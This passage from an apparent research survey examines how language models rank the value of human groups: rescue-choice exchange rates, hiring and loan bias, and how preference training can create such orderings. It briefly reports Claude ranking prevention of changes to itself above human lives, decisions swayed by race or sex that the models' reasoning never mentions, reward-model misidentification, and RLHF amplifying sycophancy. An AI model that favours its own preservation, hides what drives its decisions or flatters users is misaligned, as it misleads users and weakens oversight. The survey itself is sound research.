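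But the tilt may only be a habit for breaking ties. A shopper who doesn't care about the colour of a mug may still pick the blue one every time, yet switch as soon as the red one is a penny cheaper. A valuation, unlike a habit of this kind, persists when following it means giving something up. Khan and colleagues always set one life against one life, so their test can't distinguish a valuation from tie-breaking. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the numbers, and GPT-4o's rates were far enough from 1 to show that it gave up additional lives. Even with the critic's wording, it treated one Nigerian as equal to two Americans. This looks like more than tie-breaking, at least when the model has to choose.

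The most informative experiment would combine the two designs by offering a neutral option and unequal numbers, such as one Nigerian against three Americans. A model that counts lives equally should save the three, so answering "no preference" would depart from equality. In Khan and colleagues' version, "no preference" is both the right answer and the safe thing to say. It may therefore be a stated opinion, much like the denial GPT-4o may give when asked directly whether it ranks nationalities.

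Khan and colleagues also gave five assistants 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between human respondents in different countries. They recommend that researchers announce their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results, but they don't claim that such measurements are worthless.

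### What happens inside a writing task

People usually ask a chatbot to write something, and a choice comes up along the way. Few ask it directly which state of the world it prefers, so Trhlik and colleagues placed their questions within writing tasks. They tested five finished assistants: two Llama models from Meta, a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A line before each question named a task (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script), and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before choosing A or B. A fifth version of each question had no task. Across the ratings of countries' traits and a study of utilities, the researchers collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

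The utility study used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven regions of the world, sums of money, rescued animals, nuclear war and the model's own survival. Their broad order hardly changed from task to task. The rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.96, where 1 means the orders are identical.

The exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five versions was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio was 1.69 for the smaller Llama model and 3.68 for Claude, which was both the most capable model in the group and the most sensitive to the task.

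Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as one outcome's utility divided by another's, with "no change" set at zero, and not as a ratio between numbers of people. A factor of 2.47 therefore doesn't mean that a rate of ten lives to one becomes twenty-five to one when the model writes for Reddit. The 2.47 is also a median over every kind of pair, including dollars against elephants. It compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, and chance alone would produce some gap between them. Between two versions, the typical shift was a factor of 1.55.

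Human lives were among the least stable categories. The study had two outcomes for each region, one death prevented and one year of life added. Within this category, the rank correlation between tasks averaged 0.88 across the five models, and 0.71 between the two tasks that differed most. The design raises these correlations. A model that always ranked a prevented death above an extra year, but otherwise ordered the regions at random in each task, would average about 0.75. Some of the regional order probably holds when the task changes, but less than 0.88 suggests.

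The correlation also varied widely between models. For Qwen, it fell to 0.42 between the two most different tasks. It never fell below 0.96 for Claude, which kept its ranking of lives almost intact even though it was the most sensitive model overall. The task instead changed where Claude ranked lives relative to other things. When Claude was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing a change to itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video blog task and for none in the other tasks.

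These shifts are systematic. In the questions about countries' traits, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of the tests on the larger Llama model, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's sampling. All five models also shifted in the same direction, leaning further towards the Global South when writing a video blog and further towards the Global North when they had no task. Asking the question without a task therefore isn't a neutral baseline. Kerche and colleagues' audit asked it that way, so it probably measured its model near the end of its range that most favours the Global North. However, these tests used questions about countries' traits, not about the value of people's lives.

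### Decisions about job, loan and university applicants

Hiring questions are more realistic than rescue questions, however those are worded, because companies already use language models to screen applicants. Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave models real CVs from the information technology field and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to interview each candidate. Each CV appeared in several versions that differed only in names and similar signals of race (Black or white) and sex. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

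In the simplest version, the models treated the groups almost equally, with gaps of about two percentage points or less for the open models. The researchers then added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and the gaps grew to as much as 12 points. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each selected Black candidates for interview at a rate six to nine points higher than white candidates with the same CV. The gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever realistic detail produced a gap, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and the gaps between women and men were smaller.

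The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase praising diversity from Meta's text, which suggests that those phrases don't explain the direction of the gaps. The instructions against discrimination are another possible cause, since a model might overcorrect in response to them. All the averages the study reports come from prompts with such an instruction, so they can't rule this out.

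Reasoning only sometimes reduced the gap. When the models explained their reasoning before answering, the gap in the Meta version disappeared, but it returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. In another scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet used its built-in reasoning and still chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

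The researchers also intervened inside the open models. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they found one pattern of internal activity that distinguishes Black from white people and another that distinguishes women from men. When they held each pattern at its midpoint while the model read the CVs, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test. This is good evidence that the model's internal representation of race and sex caused the difference, rather than something incidental such as the length or rarity of the names.

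*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to loans and university admissions, with seven models. One language model proposed features that might affect a decision, and another wrote pairs of applications that differed in one of them. The researchers counted a feature only if it changed decisions significantly and rarely appeared as a justification in the model's reasoning. The effects of sex, race, ethnicity and religion ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All 22 effects of sex favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured the minority.

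Several of these 43 results test the same feature in slightly different ways, so they are not all independent, and about a third of all the effects have confidence intervals that include zero. Their uniform direction is still hard to explain by chance. It appeared even in Grok 4.1 Fast, which favoured candidates with Black-sounding names by about three points, although its predecessor, Grok 4 Fast, had valued races and sexes roughly equally in Arctotherium's rescue questions.

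The models don't necessarily favour minority applicants overall. In the loan test, both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured applicants with better English by two to five points, and the Gemma models favoured formal writing by three to four. Both preferences would disadvantage many immigrants. Arcuschin and colleagues used only one job, in software engineering, so the preference for women might be weaker or reversed in an occupation where most workers are women.

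A hiring gap of a few points can be compatible with an exchange rate of twenty lives to one. The exchange rate can be inflated if the model responds weakly to the number of lives, whereas the hiring gap is the difference in how often the model answers yes for each group. The gap may also come from the model's beliefs about candidates rather than from how much it values each group. For example, a model might assume that a woman with a given CV in a male-dominated field had to overcome more to earn it. The hiring results therefore support the direction of the race and sex rankings and show that group membership affects realistic decisions, but they don't confirm the ratios.

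### A ranking that runs the other way

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues used the original method to measure the exchange rates of Qwen3-14B, a small Alibaba model already trained as an assistant. White people ranked first, well above every other racial group, and the typical distance from equality was a factor of about 38. Most of the models in Arctotherium's survey ranked white people last, so the direction of the ranking isn't a fixed feature of language models or of the method.

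The ranking was also easy to change. Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model on about 1,000 political prompts, rewarding it for answering helpfully and for treating opposing sides of a dispute alike. None of the prompts involved trading lives. Afterwards, the model typically departed from racial equality by a factor of about 3. For religions, where it had been much closer to equality, the factor fell from about 2.6 to 2. The researchers interpret this as even-handedness spreading from politics to how the model values lives, but the trained model may instead respond more strongly to numbers.

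The study mainly examines uneven treatment in ordinary writing. When asked to attack Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique that listed abuse, colonialism and persecution. When asked to attack Islam, it refused, then wrote a short critique that blamed extremists and certain interpretations. Either answer could seem reasonable alone, so the difference is visible only when the two are compared. This example matches the direction of GPT-4o's ranking of religions, but a model can protect a religion from criticism without valuing its followers' lives more.

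### Whether a ranking motivates the model

If a model really preferred some people's survival over others', it might work harder to keep those people alive. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for this in seven instruction-tuned models. They first repeated the forced choices for countries, religions, animal species and policies. Each model's answers again fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit it.

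They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They promised the models that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a number of people from one country. Each task had one version with an outcome the model had ranked high and another with an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

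The models could do better work when prompted, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written for no cause, so the promised outcome could affect quality, at least when it was harmful enough.

The result counts against the idea that these rankings act as goals. It is weaker evidence about groups in particular, because each outcome combined a group with a number of lives. The preferred outcomes presumably often meant more people saved, and the models didn't work harder for those either. A ranking can also do harm without motivating any effort, as when a clerk ranks applicants unfairly but works no harder for the ones at the top.

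### What a measurement must survive

A leaning should count as a group valuation only if it persists through changes that ought not to matter. At a minimum, tests should swap the options and paraphrase the question. The question should also state what happens to both groups, so that the model can't treat it as a choice between news reports. Tests should use more than one name for each group, because "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" were valued very differently. The leaning should also hold in several of the tasks that people give the model. If it appears only when the model answers immediately, any report of it should say so.

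Most importantly, the test must make the model give something up to favor the group it leans toward. In a rescue question, that means saving fewer people, and the question should also allow a neutral answer. In hiring, it would mean passing over a better-qualified candidate. The two hiring studies didn't include this tradeoff because their paired applications were meant to be identical except for the feature being tested.

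GPT-4o's ranking of countries meets part of this standard. The order survived the critic's rewording, and the model chose to save fewer lives in order to follow it, but the neutral option has been tested only with equal numbers of lives. The sizes of the gaps don't meet the standard, because one change of wording cut the largest gap to about a sixth of its original size. The measuring method therefore explains much of the size of the gaps, but probably not the whole order. For race and sex, the best evidence is that models from several companies favor the same groups in rescue questions and in decisions about applicants. Those rankings have had fewer direct tests, since the critic reran only countries and religions, and Khan and colleagues only countries.

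## Theory: how preference learning can create an ordering nobody chose

Any part of a ranking that the measuring method doesn't explain must come from training. Preference training is an obvious candidate, because people's choices shape the model directly at that stage. But annotators mostly compare emails, recipes and explanations, and as far as outsiders know, nobody asks them whether a Nigerian life counts for more than an Italian one. If preference training is responsible, comparisons of ordinary answers must be able to produce an ordering of groups that no annotator held. This is mathematically possible in at least four ways.

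### Pooling annotators who disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score, whoever did the comparing. Annotators differ, and the reward model can't see which of them made a choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such unseen information hidden context, and they proved what ordinary preference learning does with it. Assume unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the possible answers, and a reward model free to give any answer any score. The scores then rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

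$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is its size, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who pick $a$ over $b$. An answer's Borda count is therefore its average win rate.

A win rate measures how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of annotators value one answer at 0.6 and another at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% value the first at 0 and the second at 1. If everyone picks the answer they value more, the first wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Yet its average value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, while the second answer's average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

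The winner depends on who is in the pool:

| Share of annotators who mildly prefer the first answer | Average value of first | Average value of second | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.29 | 0.76 | Second |
| 52% | 0.31 | 0.74 | First |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.70 | First |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.60 | First |
| 96% | 0.58 | 0.52 | First |

As the share of people with the mild preference grows from 48% to 52%, the answers' average values hardly change, but the reward model's ranking of them reverses. From there until that share reaches about 91%, the reward model prefers the answer that is worse on average.

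Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poor students. Training on users' comparisons of its answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly pleases the majority but seriously harms students who need the money, even though nobody involved wants poor students to do badly.

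When annotators rank three answers, pooling their preferences can produce an order that none of them holds. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Counting wins across all the pairings gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. The pooled order is red, blue, green, which none of the five chose, and red comes first although three of them rank blue first. If the colours stood for answers that favour three human groups, the reward model would have learned to rank the groups in that order.

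The theorem's assumptions are strong. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result needs unrestricted scores, and that a rule limited to scores linear in an answer's features can't reproduce it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a further result that RLHF follows the majority in each pair if only one evaluator labels each comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data. Blue would then rank first among the colours, but the second answer in the 60/40 example would still rank below the first, because the majority prefers the first.

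Pooling is also harmless when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores then rank answers by average value. Problems arise when one part of the pool cares much more than the rest. This plausibly happens with attitudes to groups, since people often care more about how an answer treats their own group than outsiders do.

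Inconsistent annotators also help, because their inconsistency makes win rates partly reflect how strongly people prefer an answer. Someone who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 will sometimes pick the one they value less, while someone who values them at 0 and 1 hardly ever will. In the 60/40 example, if the minority always picks the second answer, the first wins overall only if each member of the majority picks it more than five times in six, which they may well not do when their preference is so mild.

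Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much can still go wrong. They let each user choose by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, with a number $t$ for how reliably the choice follows the user's values. (They write it as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

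$$\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-t}}{1-e^{-t}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 for $t=1$ and 5 for $t=10$. The proof imagines a small minority that values one answer at 1 and all others at 0, and a majority that values that answer at 0 and the others slightly. If the two camps have the right sizes, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The data then look the same whichever answer the minority loves, so no method can find it. RLHF has a weaker guarantee than the best method: its worst-case distortion is at least about $t$ when $t$ is large, and it can grow exponentially once training must also stay close to the starting model.

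Those are worst cases, and theorists dispute how relevant they are in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* lists a reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". A method may also serve users well on average but serve a minority badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that a guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to groups of users within it. In their test on human ratings of four coffees, a method that could serve different groups differently cut the distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08. Their groups are users with different tastes, whereas a group valuation ranks the people described in the answers. These are the same groups when annotators judge answers about their own group.

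If pooling annotators' preferences produced a model's ranking of groups, the ranking would follow the mild preferences of the majority of annotators, and a modest change in the pool could reverse it. Companies with different pools should have different rankings. Most of the models in Arctotherium's survey ranked white people last, which pooling could explain only if the companies had similar annotator majorities or their data had a common source.

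### Credit for the wrong feature

A reward model can acquire a preference about groups even when the annotators have none. Suppose annotators prefer compassionate answers, and those answers happen to mention group X more often. Because the training data record which answers won but not why, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that mention X.

A simple reward model shows how. It scores an answer as

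$$r = w_C\,C + w_X\,X$$

where $C$ is 1 if the answer is compassionate and 0 otherwise, $X$ is 1 if it mentions the group, and training chooses the weights $w_C$ and $w_X$. Suppose annotators pick the more compassionate answer 80% of the time and ignore which groups it mentions. A hundred comparisons (invented figures) might look like this:

| First answer | Second answer | Pairs | First answer wins |
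|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate, mentions X | Plain, no mention | 60 | 48 |
| Compassionate, no mention | Plain, no mention | 30 | 24 |
| Plain, mentions X | Compassionate, no mention | 10 | 2 |

A reward model that can detect both features, trained on all three rows, gets this right. The best fit gives compassion a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the group a weight of zero. The model can separate the two features because compassion and the mention of X do not coincide in the second and third rows.

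Now suppose the developer collected only the first row. Any two weights that add up to 1.39 fit the data equally well. If training also penalises large weights, a common safeguard, it splits the total evenly, at 0.69 each. For two equally compassionate answers, the reward model then predicts a 67% chance that an annotator will prefer the one that mentions X, even though no annotator has shown such a preference.

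Even all three rows may not be enough if the reward model is bad at detecting compassion. Suppose it could detect only names. Of the 70 pairs in which only one answer mentions X, that answer wins 50, so the reward model would give X a weight of ln(50/20), or 0.92. Real reward models presumably fall between these two cases, since a country's name is easier to recognise than a tone. In this simple model, a group that both answers mention gets no credit, because only the difference between the two scores counts.

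The best demonstration that such errors persist despite plenty of good data is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which used simulated robots. The researchers generated about 52,000 comparisons by computer from a known "true" reward, so human prejudice could not affect the data. One task was to feed a patient with a spoon. The reward model predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on its scores succeeded only 60% of the time, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In most of the example movements the spoon approached the face from the front, so the reward model had learned to reward movement in one direction instead of closeness to the mouth. It gave a higher score to carrying the spoon behind the patient's head than to feeding the patient. In a second task, reaching for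 a target, performance improved as the researchers removed irrelevant features from the reward model's input.

A reward model can therefore be highly accurate on new pairs of the same kind and still base its scores on the wrong features. Language is far more complex than a robot arm described by a few numbers, but language reward models make this type of error too. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) write that reward models often exploit misleading correlations, including those involving length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination.

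A sound reward model should give an answer the same score when something irrelevant to quality changes, a property that *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls causal invariance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers so that a single attribute gets better or worse, and adds the resulting pairs to the training data. A similar remedy for group rankings would add pairs that differ only in the group named and train the reward model to score them equally. Annotators comparing everyday answers would rarely see such pairs.

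Under this mechanism, a group's rank would depend on the kind of answers that mention it in the preference data, regardless of what annotators think of the group. Two names for the same people could get very different scores, as "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" did in the rescue questions. Groups mentioned mainly in connection with hardship would rank high wherever annotators reward compassion, which fits GPT-4o's order of countries from roughly poorest to richest. Associations learned from pretraining text would explain both patterns equally well, so the patterns aren't evidence for preference data in particular.

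### What optimisation does to a small majority

A slight lean in the scores can become a firm habit in the finished assistant. If 55% of annotators prefer answers that favour group X, the Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, that difference changes the model's odds as follows:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{favours X})}{\pi^*(\text{favours Y})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{favours X})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{favours Y})}\times\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

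If the model starts with even odds of favouring X, a beta of 1 reproduces the annotators' 55%. A beta of 0.1 raises the share of answers favouring X to about 88%, and a beta of 0.05 raises it to about 98%.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived this rule and report that developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. They add that exaggerating the majority can be useful when annotators disagree because some made mistakes, since it corrects the errors much as a vote does. In the dataset they used, annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random.

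Where there is no right answer to recover, the same process turns chance differences in the data into a strong preference. Suppose annotators have no leaning between groups X and Y, and they make 100 comparisons between an answer that favours X and one that favours Y. More than a third of the time, one group or the other will win at least 55 of them by luck. Optimisation at a beta of 0.1 would then produce a model that favours that group at least 88% of the time. Larger datasets make these chance imbalances smaller, but a developer may have very few comparisons that bear on any given pair of groups.

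Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They identify a small beta as one cause, but the main one is a starting model that already strongly favours one answer. Even with a perfect reward model and a beta of 1, a starting model that favours Y over X by 99 to 1 will still choose X only about 2% of the time after training on annotators of whom 70% prefer X. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting model's odds were often about this uneven, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect that differences in length explain the uneven odds, since each extra token lowers a text's probability. Length has no such effect in a forced choice where both answers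 are one letter long.

Theorists attribute collapse to different parts of the objective. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because the same term has to keep the model near its starting point and keep its answers varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximizing average reward. The two accounts overlap. Xiao and colleagues show that without the penalty, a 51% majority would become 100%, so the penalty does restrain collapse, but at the usual settings it is too weak to preserve the proportions in the data.

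These figures need some caution because a value of beta is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Xiao and colleagues observe that reward models often overfit their data, and beta then partly corrects the scale. Developers also stop training well before it reaches the ideal solution.

Evidence that the mechanism works in practice comes from sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a formula for how optimisation changes any behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used so far (their beta is the inverse of this one),

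$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The left side is how much more often the trained model shows the behaviour. The covariance on the right is positive if the starting model's answers that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$. The formula isn't specific to sycophancy, so $g$ could also mean "favours group X".

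To test the theory, the researchers took questions in which a user states a mistaken belief, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then applied optimisation pressure by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As the average scores predicted, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and fell on the others.

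Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias but doesn't create one, so its source must be the reward. That is right if "the reward" means the full distribution of scores, not just the average. Suppose, in another invented example, that every answer favouring Y scores 0, while one in ten of those favouring X scores 2 and the rest score −0.3. The average for X is −0.07, so on average the reward model slightly prefers Y. If the language model starts out equally likely to favour X or Y, a beta of 10 moves it slightly towards Y. But a beta of 1 moves it to 58% for X, and a beta of 0.1 to almost 100%, because a lower beta gives more weight to the few high-scoring answers. At those two lower betas, an auditor who compared only average scores would get the direction of the bias wrong.

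The enlargement mechanism would make a model's choices between groups firmer, for example by widening the gap in how often it picks candidates from two groups. It would not by itself make exchange rates more extreme. If a reward model's scores depend on both the group and the number of lives, dividing them by a smaller beta magnifies both effects equally. If the starting model favors neither option, the exchange rate therefore stays the same, just as it does when utilities are rescaled. A rate of twenty to one would have to come from the relative weights of group and number of lives in the scores, or from the starting model.

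### Questions outside the data

Pooling, wrong credit and enlargement all start from comparisons that relate to groups in some way. Most preference data probably contain no rescue questions, in which case the data hardly constrain the scores.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, apart from a constant, the training loss is the gap between the annotators' choice probabilities and the reward model's, averaged over the pairs in the data. Pairs that never occur add nothing to the loss, whatever scores their answers get. Even when the Bradley-Terry formula fits the annotators perfectly, the guarantee that training recovers their preferences covers only pairs that occur.

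Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so preference data doesn't connect answers to different prompts. Chess ratings have the same limitation when two clubs' members have only ever played among themselves, because ratings can only be used to compare players who have never met if a chain of common opponents connects them. Even if annotators have compared thousands of replies to students' emails, no chain of comparisons links those replies to a choice between 10 Nigerians and 20 Italians.

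The reward model still scores each option, because every prompt passes through the same parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the score as representing whatever qualities the annotators used to judge the answers they saw. On an unfamiliar question, the score depends on how strongly the model already associates the new text with those qualities.

Suppose ordinary comparisons, none of them about rescue, have taught the reward model a weight of 1.39 for compassion, as in the table of pairs. In the language model it was built from, "saving people in Nigeria" activates the internal pattern for compassion at a strength of 0.3, and "saving people in Italy" at 0.1, because of how the pretraining text describes each country. The score difference is 1.39 × 0.2, or about 0.28, so the reward model would predict that 57% of annotators prefer the Nigerian option. Optimising on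 such questions with a beta of 0.1 would raise the preference for that option to 94%. The ranking in this invented example comes from combining the annotators' harmless liking for compassion with an association in the pretraining text, though neither contained a ranking of lives.

If training never includes rescue questions, the 94% doesn't follow directly, since the formula for the ideal solution applies to the prompts used in optimisation. The assistant would also have to generalise from those prompts to rescue questions, in addition to the reward model's own generalisation. DPO skips the reward model but has the same gap, as Zeng and colleagues showed with a counterexample for answers missing from the data.

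Even pairs that annotators do compare can end up in the wrong order if those comparisons are rare. Gölz and colleagues describe three answers, A, B and C, with C appearing in nearly all the comparisons. Most users love C, like A a little and have no use for B, while a tiny minority values only B. Because of that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. A would easily beat B in a direct comparison, but annotators almost never see the two together. The error does harm only when something rules out C. In their example the KL penalty does this, because the starting model hardly ever writes C.

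Rescue questions have a similar structure. The popular answer would be neutral, such as saying that all lives are equal. Annotators may often have compared neutral answers with ones that favour one group, but they would seldom have compared two answers that favour different groups. A forced choice rules out the neutral answer and leaves the two answers whose order the training data establish least well.

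If a group valuation arises this way, it should depend on the language model from which the developer built the reward model, so the same preference data could produce different rankings with different base models. The theory doesn't predict which group would rank first. The distortion results don't either, because Gölz and colleagues deliberately set aside how preferences carry over from one prompt to another.

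### Why the equations can't name the cause

A finished model that picks the option favouring X 88% of the time could have reached that rate in three ways. It may have started from even odds and been trained with a beta of 0.1 on preferences from annotators, 55% of whom favoured X. The annotators may instead have had no leaning, and the model already favoured X 88% of the time before preference training. Or perhaps no annotator ever compared answers about the two groups, and associations from pretraining gave X an advantage of 0.20 in the score.

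The direction of a ranking doesn't show which mechanism produced it either, because each mechanism can put any group on top, given suitable inputs. Qwen3-14B's ranking, which puts white people first, therefore fits the theory as well as the opposite ranking in most other models. The inputs that would settle the matter are how annotators split on answers about groups, which qualities appear with which groups in the preference data, the scale of the scores and the value of beta. Companies mostly don't disclose these for leading commercial models.

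Theorems therefore cannot show that any of these mechanisms produced a ranking measured in a deployed model. The supporting experiments, which concern coffee, robot arms and sycophancy, show only that the mechanisms can operate. To find out which ones do operate on human groups, researchers have to intervene. They can change only the name of the group in a text and check whether a reward model's score changes, or keep the preference data fixed and change the base model.

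## What reward models score when they meet names and dialects of groups

A reward model is easier to examine than an assistant because it gives every text a numerical score and never refuses or hedges. A researcher can change one word of an answer and measure how much the score changes. If a reward model learns a ranking of human groups from preference data, its scores should show some evidence of that ranking before they are used to train an assistant.

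### Every word in the vocabulary as an answer

Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary as a separate answer, about 256,000 tokens for the models based on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3 family. Nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model agrees with recorded preferences.

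The results differed even between two models from the same developer. The smaller one gave high scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest scores to slurs, swear words and words for rape and murder. "Blacks" was among its 22 lowest-scoring tokens, with the same score as "pathologist". The larger one gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in its vocabulary.

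Those two nouns are a poor test by themselves, because hostile writers use them more than friendly ones do, as with "illegal aliens" in the rescue questions. Christian and colleagues used the neutral phrase "Black people" in a comparison with human judgements from the website EloEverything. Visitors to the site see two Wikipedia entries with pictures and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" The site turns their choices into Elo ratings. The researchers collected about 1.8 million choices that 12,515 visitors had made among some 7,500 entries, then had the reward models score each entry's name as the answer to a similar question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

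The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, in the top 3% of entries, while the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average, in the bottom eighth. Sexual terms also fell, with "Human sexual activity" going from 45th to 5,913th. But "Electronics" fell from 78th to 3,966th, so a large drop doesn't always involve a sensitive subject. Overall, the models' rankings agreed only loosely with the visitors' rankings. Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between models and humans and 0.55 between pairs of models.

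Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training caused the low scores for groups. Annotators often compare a safe answer with an offensive one and reject the offensive one. If the names of minorities appear mostly in the rejected answers, a reward model can learn to penalize the names as well as the insults. This would be the error described in the theory above, except that the model penalizes the wrong feature instead of rewarding it. Hate-speech detectors have similarly flagged harmless sentences because they contained words such as "Muslim" or "mosque". The drop in scores for sexual terms also fits this explanation. But developers document their training data so poorly that Christian and colleagues could not trace the scores to particular examples.

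Their question about the worst thing ever gives some support to the explanation. If a low score meant contempt for a group, the group's name should score well as an answer to that question. The researchers searched for the lowest-scoring two-token answers in the smallest model by repeatedly swapping tokens. For both "greatest" and "worst", the search found "Jews" next to a fragment of computer code, with scores of about −11.2 and −11.9. The code fragments account for some of this, since code scores badly on any such question. Evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions.

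A score therefore mixes how good a thing is with how acceptable it is to mention. Write $r_{+}(w)$ for the score of a word $w$ as the greatest thing and $r_{-}(w)$ for its score as the worst thing. A rough way to separate the two parts is

$$\text{standing}(w) = \frac{r_{+}(w)-r_{-}(w)}{2}, \qquad \text{acceptability}(w) = \frac{r_{+}(w)+r_{-}(w)}{2}$$

"Love" has high standing because it scores much better as the greatest thing than as the worst. "Depends" has high acceptability, while "Jews" has very low acceptability. The scores for each question have an arbitrary zero, so they are meaningful only when compared between words. The comparison with EloEverything used only favourable questions, so the low rank of "Black people" could come from either low standing or low acceptability.

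There are other reasons not to read that rank as a measure of worth. EloEverything's visitors are volunteers, not a representative sample, and they have no particular reason to answer sincerely. "Which do you rank higher?" also invites judgements of importance, and the visitors ranked "Universe" first. They ranked "The Holocaust" last, and most of the reward models ranked it considerably higher, but that doesn't imply approval of it. Few people would name any ethnic group as the greatest thing ever, and a reward model might give "White people" a low score for the same reason. A low score for one group doesn't establish a ranking of groups.

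### African American Language

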